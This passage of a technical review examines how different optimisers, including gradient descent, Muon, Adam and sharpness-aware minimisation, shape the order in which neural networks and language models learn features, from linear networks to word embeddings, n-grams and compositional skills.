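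The two optimisers also pass through different maps on the way to the same solution. Gradient descent passes close to the best map of rank one. Spectral descent computes the correct map with every mode's strength capped at $t^2$, so its map has rank two from the first step. Smaller starting weights barely change this, because under spectral descent the speed of growth doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

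### Frequency loses most of its effect

For inputs with unequal variances, Vasudeva and colleagues found that a linear network with $L$ layers finishes a mode at time

$$\left(\frac{s}{v}\right)^{1/L},$$

where $v$ is again the input variance along the mode. The ratio $s/v$ is the mode's final weight. Raising the frequency of an item tends to raise both $s$ and $v$, so much of its effect cancels. Vasudeva and colleagues illustrate this with three classes that make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the data. By their formula, a two-layer network finishes the commonest class at 0.89 and the rarest at 0.78. Under gradient descent from small weights, the rarest class would take roughly 2.5 times as long as the commonest.

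In the earlier example, a rule shared by 100 regular items has a final weight of 10, and an exception has a final weight of 1. A two-layer network trained with spectral descent finishes learning the exception at time 1 and the rule at time 3.16, regardless of how often each appears. Gradient descent from very small weights learns the exception first only if it appears more than ten times as often as each regular item. The calculation assumes exact averages over the data, but a small batch usually contains no examples of a rare item.

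Extra layers separate the modes more sharply under gradient descent but bring their finishing times closer together under spectral descent. With four layers, the rule would finish at 1.78 instead of 3.16.

Experiments with Muon itself agree with part of this account. Vasudeva and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which some classes had 20 times as many examples as others. Muon left a smaller accuracy gap between common and rare classes than methods that rescale the whole gradient or use only its signs, especially early in training. Small transformers trained on simple children's stories improved faster with Muon than with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on small random batches) or Adam, on both frequent and rare tokens.

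They also trained networks to identify organisms from their attributes, much like the canary and salmon task. Gradient descent learned the distinction between plants and animals first, while Muon learned broad and fine distinctions at more similar rates. These experiments are better evidence that Muon learns modes at equal speeds than that the weakest mode finishes first.

### Two features in one image

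Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether the contrast holds in a nonlinear network. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so either the shape or the pixel alone was enough to identify the digit. They then trained a small convolutional network with SGD or Muon for 10 passes through the data and tested it on images without the pixel and on images whose pixel indicated the wrong digit.

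Networks trained with SGD relied on the shape alone for much longer than networks trained with Muon. By the end of training, the Muon networks followed the pixel more often than the shape when the two conflicted, while the SGD networks still favoured the shape. A linear classifier fitted to the last hidden layer could read both features throughout training, so the networks did not lose one feature as they gained the other.

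These results match the linear theory if the shape is the stronger feature, but Dragutinović and colleagues inferred the strengths from the networks' behaviour instead of calculating them from the data. Their experiment with the pixel's brightness is a better test, because a brighter pixel correlates more strongly with the label. When the pixel was dim, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel, and when it was bright, Muon did better. One would expect this if SGD favours whichever feature is stronger and Muon learns both together.

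### Shared structure

Learning everything at once can also stop a network from picking up what different examples have in common. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source represented the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network had to map each number to a fixed output. All the sources and destinations shared one hidden layer, and training included only 14 of the 49 possible source-destination pairs.

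The networks trained with SGD and spectral descent both fitted the training pairs perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the correct outputs for the other 35 pairs. Its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the smallest that can solve the task. The hidden layer of the spectral descent network had a much higher effective rank.

The explanation is similar to the reason a widely shared rule has a strong mode. Under gradient descent, weights that serve many pairs receive gradients from all of them, so a shared solution grows faster than a separate solution for each pair. Spectral descent makes the growth rate independent of the number of pairs, so the shared solution loses its speed advantage.

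Attention heads lose their separate stages too. For in-context regression with linear attention, Dragutinović and colleagues proved that spectral descent trains all the heads together, whereas gradient descent from small weights trains them one at a time. Their proof assumes as many heads as input directions, with each head starting along a different direction. Its three weights grow at speed 1 until their product reaches $1/v$, so in the limit of long sequences the head finishes at time

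$$v^{-1/3}.$$

With variances of 4 and 1, the heads finish at 0.63 and 1. Unlike the stronger mode in a linear network, the direction with the larger variance finishes first here, because it needs a smaller final weight. Under gradient descent, the plateau before a head grows is proportional to $1/v^2$, so with equal starting weights it would be 16 times as long for the direction with variance 1.

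In simulations with 20 heads and two input directions, gradient descent activated only the heads it needed and spectral descent activated all of them.

### Counting around a cycle

Dragutinović and colleagues also trained a two-layer softmax transformer, with two heads in each layer, to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers. Each sequence used a fixed step. For example, a step of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. The training data included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and they tested the model on a step of −2.

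The transformer trained with SGD predicted the new sequences nearly as well as those with a step of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly. The SGD-trained model relied more on one head than the other, while the Muon-trained model used both about equally. The difference remained with three or four heads per layer. The model trained with Adam also failed to learn the unseen step.

However, SGD also failed on the new step when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation (which rescales the activity at each layer), added feedforward layers or reduced the rank of each head from 12 to 8. Language models normally use the first three, so the experiment does not show that SGD would generalise better in a language model.

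One follow-up did test the proposed mechanism. The researchers trained the transformer with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but made the heads start learning one after another, and the query and key weights within each head start row by row. The model then learned the unseen step better than with ordinary AdamW, although the result varied a lot with the learning rate. Introducing the training steps gradually did not help Muon.

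### Adam and individual weights

Adam divides the step for each weight by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. Without its running averages, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Dragutinović and colleagues note that in a diagonal linear network, sign descent follows the same path as spectral descent, so it also learns all the features at equal speed.

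In a fully connected network, a mode is usually spread over many weights, and its learning time then depends on how it is spread. Take a single-layer network with whitened inputs, zero starting weights and the matrix

$$\Sigma_{yx}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},$$

whose modes have strengths 4 and 2. All four gradients are positive at first, so sign descent raises all four weights equally. This grows only the stronger mode, which reaches strength 2 at time 1. The two off-diagonal weights then stop at 1 while the others continue to 3, which adds equally to both modes, and the modes finish together at time 3.

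In input and output coordinates that line up with the modes, the matrix is diagonal, with entries 4 and 2. Sign descent then finishes the weaker mode at time 2 and the stronger one at time 4. The order differs between the two sets of coordinates, even though the mode strengths are the same. Gradient descent and spectral descent would each behave the same way in both.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent and Adam in a two-layer ReLU network. The data had one cluster of negative examples on the left and two clusters of positive examples on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the negative cluster.

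Gradient descent provably turns every neuron towards the horizontal direction, which gives a straight boundary that ignores the vertical feature. Sign descent sends some neurons along the diagonals instead, and the resulting bent boundary uses both features. The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss. Simulations with Adam also gave a bent boundary.

This is indirect evidence about learning order, since the theorems describe the directions that neurons eventually reach. The network trained with gradient descent never learns the second feature, so we can't infer from this how early Adam learns it. On several datasets with misleading features, Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam was more accurate than SGD on the groups of examples where the models did worst. Dragutinović and colleagues found the opposite for their dim pixels, where Adam could also do worse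 than SGD on the digits alone.

### Rare tokens under Adam

Adam also weakens the effect of frequency. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), SGD made little or no progress on infrequent tokens, while Adam made progress on tokens of every frequency group. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) studies a linear model that predicts each word from the one before it. When word frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the tenth most common word is a tenth as common as the first, gradient descent does worse as the vocabulary grows.

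Frequency still matters under Adam. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, analysed the score that a language model's output layer gives to a rare token. The gradient lowers the score slightly each time the token is absent and raises it a lot each time the token appears. Adam's estimate of the typical gradient size is largest just after the token appears, so Adam shrinks the upward step more than the many downward steps that follow. The predicted probability therefore settles below the token's true frequency.

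Let $\kappa$ be the average number of steps between appearances divided by the number of steps over which the optimiser forgets old gradient sizes. For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, Kar derived the ratio of the predicted probability to the true frequency when a rare token appears at regular intervals:

$$\frac{\kappa}{2\left(e^{\kappa/2}-1\right)}.$$

The ratio is 0.77 for $\kappa=1$ and 0.03 for $\kappa=10$. With a batch of 4,096 tokens and a common setting for the optimiser's memory, $\kappa$ is above 10 for tokens rarer than about one in 800,000. A lower learning rate does not remove the bias. In simulations with $\kappa$ above about 2, the bias was larger for tokens that appeared at random intervals, and adding momentum made little difference. SGD had almost no bias.

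A model trained with Adam can therefore start learning rare tokens sooner than one trained with SGD and still predict the very rarest tokens less often than it should. Kar's analysis covers only the solution that training converges to, so it does not predict when a token is learned.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, measures the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to update the original weights. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how SAM changes learning in linear attention with several heads.

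With small $\rho$ and a condition on the curvature of the loss, SAM and gradient descent have the same fixed points. Early in a head's growth, its weight $a$ along a direction with input variance $v$ obeys

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=v^2a\left(a-\frac{2\rho}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

Gradient descent gives the same equation with $\rho=0$, so SAM learns every direction more slowly. Gangavarapu and colleagues proved that SAM also makes the learning times more even if $\rho$ is small compared with the starting weights.

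The equation implies only a slight change in spacing, because $v^2$ multiplies the whole right-hand side. Suppose two directions have variances 2 and 1, their weights start at 0.01, and the early phase ends when they reach 0.079 and 0.1. These endpoints follow from the proof's assumption that each weight reaches the same fraction of its final value. Gradient descent takes 22 τ and 90 τ, a ratio of 4.12. With $\rho=0.0078$, SAM takes 61 τ and 245 τ, a ratio of 4.05. In simulations of whole training runs, Gangavarapu and colleagues saw more evenly spaced drops in the loss, but the early equation can explain only a small part of any large change in spacing.

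### Noise from small batches

Even without rescaling, SGD differs from the theory because each batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) models this noise with a separate random equation for each mode, assuming whitened inputs and weights that stay aligned with the modes and balanced between layers.

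A single example's gradient is a product of the error and the weights in the other layers. The noise along a mode therefore peaks partway through learning, since the weights are small at the start and the error is small at the end. If the target outputs contain no random errors, the noise disappears once the mode is learned. Otherwise, the mode keeps fluctuating around its final value.

In a six-layer linear network with five modes, SGD kept the plateaus and learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent, strongest first, but took longer to learn each one. Experiments without the assumptions about the weights gave qualitatively similar results. These findings support using the theory for SGD in linear networks, as long as learning happens in separate stages.

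Spectral descent handles noise less well. Once it has learned a mode, the remaining gradient along that mode is mostly noise, but the optimiser still scales this noise up to a full step. Dragutinović and colleagues found that the learned strengths then oscillated around their correct values, even with momentum.

### What the data can still determine

The data determine which modes exist and how large each one's final weight must be, but the optimiser determines which property of the data sets the learning order. In the earlier example, the two uncorrelated inputs have variances 1 and 0.25, mode strengths 1 and 2, and final weights 1 and 8.

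| Training | Quantity that sets the order | Learned first |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one layer | Input variance, largest first | First input |
| Gradient descent, two layers, small weights | Mode strength, largest first | Second input |
| Spectral descent, small weights | Final weight, smallest first | First input |

All three quantities come from $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_{yx}$, so in linear networks we can still predict the order before training. But we can't expect every optimiser to follow a single ranking of the parts of a task based on the data alone. For sign descent, we also need to know how the modes are spread over individual weights, which depends on the choice of coordinates.

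Changing the training data still affects accuracy under Adam and Muon. Gangavarapu and colleagues used a small language model to find the roughly 38 percent of examples in a mathematics dataset that it learned late, then repeated those examples when fine-tuning larger models. Accuracy on mathematics tests rose with both AdamW and Muon, by up to 18 percent compared with training on the original data. Repeating the same number of random examples made little difference, and repeating examples that the small model learned early lowered accuracy. The researchers measured the larger models' final accuracy, so they did not establish that repetition made those models learn the late-learned examples sooner.

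## How much of the learning order in language models does the theory predict?

The theory closely predicts the learning order in simple word-embedding models. It also gives reasons why language models learn the statistics of short phrases before those of long ones, but nobody seems to have published a prediction, based on measured mode strengths, of the order in which a full transformer learns from ordinary text. The theory is least useful for skills that combine other skills, because many of them have no corresponding mode in the training data.

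### Word embeddings learn one mode at a time

Word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, learns an embedding for each word. Training raises the dot product of two words' embeddings if the words often appear near each other in text, and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the share of nearby word pairs that consist of $i$ and $j$. If words appeared independently, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$.

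Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that is accurate for small weights. They also weighted the word pairs so that every pair counts equally. Training then fits the table of all dot products to the matrix

$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12\left(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\right)}.$$

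An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they appear together three times as often as that, and −2 if they never do. It can't exceed 2. Only the ratio of $P_{ij}$ to $P_iP_j$ matters, so word frequency cancels. Two words with frequencies of 1 in 100 get the same entry as two words with frequencies of 1 in 100,000 if each pair appears together three times as often as chance predicts.

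The cancellation comes from the weighting of the pairs. If every pair counted in proportion to how often it occurs, small embeddings would at first grow along the modes of $P_{ij}-P_iP_j$, and the entry for the common pair would be a million times larger than the entry for the rare one. Word2vec randomly skips many occurrences of frequent words, and Karkada and colleagues argue that its recommended settings come close to weighting all pairs equally.

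Because $M^\star$ is symmetric, each mode pairs a pattern of words with itself, and its strength is an eigenvalue $\lambda$. Starting from a small value, the learned strength $u$ follows

$$\frac{du}{dt}=u\,(\lambda-u),$$

which is the logistic equation of the two-layer linear network with a different unit of time, so the embeddings acquire the modes of $M^\star$ strongest first. Karkada and colleagues derived this exactly for embeddings that start aligned with the modes. For tiny random embeddings, they dropped terms that become small and conjecture that the argument can be made rigorous. They needed no assumption about the statistics of the text, since equal weighting does the work that whitened inputs did in the linear network.

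They then trained their model on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The modes grew along the predicted curves, even though the experiment used small batches and larger starting weights than the theory assumes. Word2vec itself went through similar steps, with some mixing between modes. The first three modes in both models separated words typical of biographies, government and geography. By about the hundredth mode, the groups of words no longer had an obvious meaning.

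Comparing the finished embeddings on analogies, such as *man* is to *woman* as *king* is to *queen*, is a check on the matrix.

| Embeddings | Analogies completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Approximate model | 65.1% |
| Strongest modes of $M^\star$, computed without training | 66.3% |
| Strongest modes of $\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$, computed without training | 8.4% |

Word2vec would reproduce the matrix in the last row if its embeddings were long enough. With 200 numbers per word, they are far too short, and gradient descent ends at a different approximation. So knowing what a model would learn with unlimited capacity is not enough to predict what it learns first.

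A familiar concept can span several modes. Karkada and colleagues found that the difference between the embeddings of word pairs such as *went* and *going* was spread mainly over a handful of modes. As the model learned more modes, it first captured more of what the pairs had in common and later added mostly noise. Tense therefore has no single strength from which to calculate a learning time.

### Categories from co-occurrence

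Word co-occurrence in text can produce the same broad-to-fine order that the table of properties produced in the canary and salmon example. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, and found that words closer together in this hierarchy appear near each other in text more often. For a regular tree of words, they proved that if $M^\star$ depends only on distance in the hierarchy and falls as that distance grows, its strongest modes separate the broad branches and weaker modes separate the finer ones.

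Their example tree has *organism* at the top, *plant* and *animal* below it, and *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish* at the bottom. They fitted the decay of $M^\star$ with $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, where $d$ is the number of links between two words. Putting this formula into the learning equation above gives the learning order for an embedding model with only these seven words.

| Mode | Strength | Half-learning time from a start of 0.001 |
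|---|---|---|
| All seven words, with the same sign | 3.47 | 2.35 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 | 4.16 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 | 4.16 |

Nava and Wyart studied trained embeddings, not the order of learning. They found the predicted splits in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. The modes of $M^\star$ therefore describe a trained transformer's geometry well, which makes it plausible, but does not show, that the transformer learned the splits in the order the theory predicts.

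### Next-word prediction

A language model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, called the context. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, simplified this problem by replacing the transformer's internal layers with a freely adjustable vector for each distinct context. The resulting model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with one input neuron per context.

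Their matrix $\widetilde S$ has a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry starts as 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training data and 0 otherwise, and each column's average is then subtracted. With squared loss and a small initialisation, the equations are those of Saxe and colleagues, and a mode of strength $\sigma$ appears at a time proportional to $1/\sigma$.

That result does not cover cross-entropy. An earlier theorem for that loss describes the end of training. As regularisation shrinks to zero, the pattern of the model's scores depends only on which words ever follow which contexts, and $\widetilde S$ approximates this pattern well. Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed that the modes that end up largest start growing earlier, but could not prove it because modes interact under cross-entropy. They describe squared loss as a first-order approximation near zero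 weights.

There is a reason to doubt that $\widetilde S$ also controls the start of training. When all scores are zero, the model gives each of the $V$ words in the vocabulary a probability of $1/V$. Under cross-entropy, the gradient then pushes up the score of word $z$ in context $j$ in proportion to

$$\pi_j\left(p_{z\mid j}-\frac1V\right),$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of the context and $p_{z\mid j}$ is the fraction of the time that $z$ follows it. If *sat* follows a context 99 times and *levitated* follows it once, $\widetilde S$ has the same entry for both words, but the initial push on *sat* is about 99 times as strong. Frequency should therefore matter more early in training than the final pattern of scores suggests.

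Word frequency still affects $\widetilde S$, because a word that follows many different contexts fills many entries. Zhao and Thrampoulidis illustrate this with an image classifier trained on two digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. The strengths of the differences between the two common digits, between common and rare digits, and between the two rare digits are in the ratio 3.16:2.35:1. By step 13, the network told the common digits apart but misclassified the rare ones. At step 55 it confused only the two rare digits, and by step 60 it made no mistakes. They also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that hunts in groups is the wolf". It separated animals from plants within 20 passes through the data and learned narrower groups between passes 40 and 200.

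*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) is a reason to be cautious about relying on squared loss. In its simulations of a related embedding model without the squared loss used by Karkada and colleagues, longer training filters out the weaker modes, whereas in their model it adds them. In the simulations, the modes themselves stayed fixed throughout training, and the paper has no explanation for this.

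### Topic first or grammar first?

Word2vec learns topics first, whereas language models seem to start with grammar. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) compared the internal activity of a recurrent language model, a type of network older than the transformer, with that of models trained to label words. They found that the language model learned parts of speech earlier than topics.

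The two results are compatible if each learning order follows the modes of a different matrix. Word2vec learns from which words appear near each other, regardless of order, and nearby words tend to share a topic. A next-word table records which words can follow a given phrase. For example, the words that can follow *wanted to* are verbs. In small samples of children's stories and Wikipedia, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that combinations of the five to seven strongest modes of $\widetilde S$ picked out groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months. They call the groups mostly grammatical, but attribute this partly to the small samples and to contexts of only two to six words.

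Past-tense verbs again appear as a combination of modes, so the earlier example, in which *-ed* and *came* competed and each had its own strength, is simpler than what happens in a language model. To apply the theory to text, one has to choose a matrix and then work out how a skill is distributed over its modes.

### Word frequencies, then pairs, then longer phrases

The best evidence on learning order in ordinary pretraining is about n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ words. The n-gram probability of a word is how often it follows the previous $n-1$ words in the training text. The unigram probability ($n=1$) is the word's frequency.

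*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared these probabilities with the predictions of 1,418 saved versions of language models. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and used the transformer, Mamba or RWKV architecture. The test words came from sentences that were not in any model's training data.

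Early in training, a model's predictions correlated best with word frequency. The correlation then peaked for two-word sequences, later for three-word sequences, and so on up to five words. After each peak, the predictions moved away from the shorter sequences, and did so more in larger models. Michaelov and colleagues also report that Belrose and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they compared whole probability distributions with those of one-word and two-word models.

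Differences in architecture mattered little when Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two of the models gave to the test words had a correlation of at least 0.93. This agreement would be expected if the data determined the learning order, as the theory requires. But word frequency accounts for much of the variation in probability between words, so models could agree this well and still differ in when they learn particular phrases.

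Word frequency, n-gram probability and how similar a word's meaning is to that of its context together explained up to 98 percent of the variance in the models' predictions. This figure describes how well these simple statistics match a model at a given moment. It does not predict when the model will learn anything. Michaelov and colleagues did not calculate mode strengths.

### Why n-grams are moments

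The n-gram sequence has a precise connection to $\Sigma_{yx}$. If each word is represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that word's position, the average of these lists over a text gives the frequency of each word, which is the first moment of the data. The second moment is the average of every product of an entry from one word's list with an entry from the next word's list. A product is 1 only if both words are the ones in question, so its average is the probability of that pair. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) gives the result for any length, where the moment that multiplies $k$ successive words is the table of probabilities for sequences of $k$ words.

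Refinetti and colleagues (2023) had found that image classifiers first use the means and covariances of their inputs and later use higher moments. With words represented this way, a language model that learns longer n-grams later is also moving from lower to higher moments.

The linear theory predicts its first step. If a two-layer linear network receives one word and predicts the next, its $\Sigma_{yx}$ is the table of word pairs. Take a language with two equally common words, in which the next word repeats the previous one 70 percent of the time:

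$$\Sigma_{yx}=\begin{pmatrix}0.35&0.15\\0.15&0.35\end{pmatrix}=0.5\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+0.2\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The mode of strength 0.5 predicts both words equally often whatever came before, as a model using only word frequencies would. The mode of strength 0.2 adds the tendency to repeat. From a starting strength of 0.001, the network half-learns the two modes at 6.9 τ and 15 τ, so it matches the unigram probabilities before the pair probabilities.

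A linear network can't learn three-word statistics. If it receives the last two words through separate input neurons, it adds up what each one predicts, so it can't represent a continuation that depends on their combination. That requires products of inputs, as parity did.

### Two reasons to learn short contexts first

We can supply the products by giving a linear network one input neuron for each two-word context. Short contexts still produce stronger modes, because more examples share them. Suppose the last word of the context predicts the next word well, and 100 different, equally common words come before it. By the formula $p\sqrt{nk}$, replacing the one-word context with 100 two-word contexts, each a hundredth as frequent, makes the association ten times weaker. Any detail that applies to only one of the 100 longer contexts is weaker still.

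Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, give a different reason, which does not depend on how often a context occurs. They analysed how a token's embedding changes during training from small weights. One part of the gradient reflects which outputs tend to go with the token alone. Further parts reflect which outputs go with the token combined with one other context token, with two others, and so on. Each extra context token multiplies its part of the gradient by another embedding. If embeddings start with a size of about 0.01, the part with one extra token is about 100 times smaller than the part for the token alone, and the part with two is about 10,000 times smaller.

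The suppression disappears as the embeddings grow. Yao and colleagues find that late in training the parts of the gradient are comparable in size and that, under their conditions, the part with the most context tokens is the largest. In a network trained on addition, the embeddings of numbers first became arranged in numerical order, which matches what each number predicts by itself. The embeddings of odd and even numbers separated later, which matches the statistics of numbers in combination. For attention, the size of each part also depends on the attention scores. Yao and colleagues report that the analysis extends to the training of a real language model.

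In ordinary text, the effects of mode strength and number of factors are hard to tell apart. A five-word phrase is usually rarer than a two-word phrase, and predicting its last word also requires combining more embeddings. The n-gram curves of Michaelov and colleagues would look much the same under either explanation. Long but very common phrases like *the United States of* should distinguish the two. If mode strength determines the order, a model should learn such a phrase before many rare word pairs. If the number of factors dominates, the model should learn the phrase after those pairs, unless the last word or two are enough for the prediction.

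### The plateau before recalling facts

Zucchet and colleagues (2025) trained language models on made-up facts about individuals and found that performance plateaued before the models could recall the facts. The linear theory can partly predict this kind of plateau.

Suppose a text mentions 10,000 people equally often and gives each person's birthplace, one of 100 equally common cities. A linear network has one input neuron for each name and one that is always on, which represents the words *was born in*. The strongest mode connects this shared neuron to all the cities and has strength 0.1. The modes that connect names to cities have strength

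$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000\times100}}=0.001.$$

Starting from 0.001, the network half-learns the shared mode at 23 τ and the individual birthplaces at about 4,600 τ. During the plateau in between, it gives every city a probability of 1 in 100 for every person, because it has learned that the answer is a city but not which city goes with which person. With four times as many people, each mentioned a quarter as often, the plateau would last about twice as long. The network would learn the birthplaces of more frequently mentioned people sooner, and Zucchet and colleagues did find shorter plateaus when some people appeared more often than others.

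The calculation is for a linear network with a neuron reserved for each name, but a transformer has to find the name in the sentence. Zucchet and colleagues link the plateau to the formation of the attention circuits that recall relies on. The copy task discussed earlier has a similar long plateau even though no token is rare. A plateau before recall could therefore come from the weakness of the individual facts, the slow start of selective attention, or both. Varying the number of people while keeping the sentences fixed would test the first cause. The second could be tested with a fixed set of people whose names appear at unpredictable positions.

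### Skills built from other skills

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, which found similar learning orders across models, also tested whether models learn combined skills after their parts. It used 53 simple tasks, such as turning *write* into *writing* or putting a word in capitals, and 38 tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning *write* into *WRITING*. The models learned copying first, then simple operations on words, then tasks that required knowledge, such as translation, and finally many harder and combined tasks.

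In 54 of 76 comparisons, a combined task reached the accuracy threshold no earlier than either of its component tasks. In 19 it reached the threshold before one component, and in 3 before both. Those 3 all involved giving a word's first letter. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, so "no earlier" includes ties that closer checkpoints might have resolved.

Mode strength does not obviously predict this order. A matrix of word and context statistics has strong entries for *write* and *writing*, but prompts for the *-ing* form in capitals hardly ever occur in the training text. Without a correlation in the data, the combined skill has no strength to compare with the strengths of its parts. To perform it, the model must already be able to do both steps and apply one to the result of the other.

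Part of the learning order may come from how the accuracies of separate steps combine. If a task needs two independent steps, its accuracy is the product of theirs. Two steps that are each right 80 percent of the time give 64 percent, and both would have to reach about 89 percent before the combined task reached 80. If a task counts as learned once its accuracy reaches a fixed threshold, the combined task would come last even if the model learned nothing new to perform it. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* found that its learning orders agreed across models only with fixed thresholds. The agreement fell substantially when it defined emergence as reaching a fraction of each model's best performance on a task.

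*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) shows how a linear model could chain facts together. The model represents entities and relations as embeddings and is trained so that, for each fact that leads from *a* to *b*, the embedding of *a* plus the embedding of the relation equals the embedding of *b*. Each fact adds rows to a constraint matrix in proportion to how often it appears. In a shallow version of the model, the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these rows determine how fast each combination of embeddings improves.

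In this model, the error on a two-step question is the sum of the errors on its two facts, because the entity in the middle cancels. Once the model has learned both facts, it can answer the two-step question without ever having seen it. Before then it usually can't, though the two errors could happen to cancel. Only the frequency of the individual facts matters. This grounds the order of parts before wholes in the data, but only for relations that work like addition. Nobody has shown that a transformer combines capital letters and verb endings in this way.

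*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* predicted how accuracy on a held-out combined task would develop during training, with an $R^2$ between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. The predictions used the learning curves of other tasks that produced similar activity inside the model. This is evidence that learning order has a regular structure, but the prediction requires the trained model and its learning curves, not just the data.

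### What a model's outputs hide

All these learning times are measured from the models' outputs, and the last layer can delay when the outputs show what earlier layers have learned. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies this layer, the readout, a weight matrix that turns a model's hidden activity into a score for every token. Given the prompt *The keys to the cabinet*, Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints, preferred *is* to *are* after 1,000 training steps. When He and colleagues applied the readout from the end of training to the same hidden activity, the preference switched to the correct *are*.

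The readout of the Pythia models reorganised early, between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training. By then, a linear classifier could already extract some information from the hidden activity, such as whether a subject was singular or plural, that the models' outputs did not yet show. Many of the transitions that researchers have dated fall in this early part of training.

He and colleagues tested whether the readout matrix's learning speed matters by training small, 31-million-parameter models that differed only in that matrix's learning rate. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier and closed the gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once.

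The two-layer linear network behaves similarly. If its second layer learns $m$ times as fast as the first, the weights grow at a rate of $\sqrt m\,s/\tau$ instead of $s/\tau$ while they are small. Setting $m=4$ therefore halves the waiting time for every mode but doesn't change their order. The linear network also has a gap between hidden activity and outputs. The hidden activity along a mode grows as $\sqrt u$, so it has reached 10 percent of its final size when the output has reached only 1 percent, and a classifier fitted to the hidden activity can make up for its small size. An experiment on learning order should therefore measure both hidden activity and outputs.

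### The test that is missing

No study seems to have tested the theory directly by measuring mode strengths in a real corpus and using them to predict the learning order of a full transformer trained on it, but several have carried out parts of this test. Karkada and colleagues measured mode strengths in Wikipedia and predicted learning times, but for word2vec-like models. Jones and McClelland, and later Zhao and Thrampoulidis, compared modes with the learning order of very small transformers on artificial sentences. Chen and Murfet calculated modes from the Pile, the text collection on which the Pythia models trained, to study which patterns affect a measure of the loss surface around a trained model, but did not predict when the model learns each pattern.

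Such a test would begin with a choice of matrix, and the candidates treat frequency differently.

| Matrix, for context $i$ and next word $j$ | How frequency enters |
|---|---|
| $P_{ij}-P_iP_j$ | Common contexts and words have the largest entries |
| $M^\star_{ij}$ | Only the ratio to chance counts |
| $\widetilde S$ | Through the number of different contexts that a word follows |

Under cross-entropy, the matrix $P_{ij}-P_iP_j$ most plausibly determines what a model learns just after word frequencies. Once the model predicts every word at its overall frequency in every context, the gradient pushes the score of word $j$ in context $i$ in proportion to this difference. If $P_i$ is the frequency of the context, the formula also covers contexts of several words. The experimenter would have to choose the matrix before looking at any learning curve, because a matrix chosen afterwards could fit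 almost any order.

Karkada and colleagues built and decomposed $M^\star$ for single-word contexts, using 10,000 words, in about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. Longer contexts are harder because 10,000 words form 100 million possible pairs and a trillion possible triples. Most of these never occur, so the test would have to use a selection of common ones.

The next step is to measure how much of each mode the model's predictions contain at many checkpoints, as Jones and McClelland did. Checkpoints would have to be dense in the first few percent of training. Repeating the measurement with the final readout would show how much of any delay comes from the last layer. The formula then predicts the relative learning times, with one factor fitted to convert its unit of time into training steps, as Nam and colleagues did for their network.

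A high correlation between predicted and measured learning times would be weak evidence for the theory, because frequent patterns, short patterns and strong modes mostly coincide. A better test uses patterns for which mode strength, frequency and length predict different learning times, such as common long phrases or frequent contexts that barely help predict the next word. Mode strength would have to predict the learning times of these patterns better than frequency or length alone.

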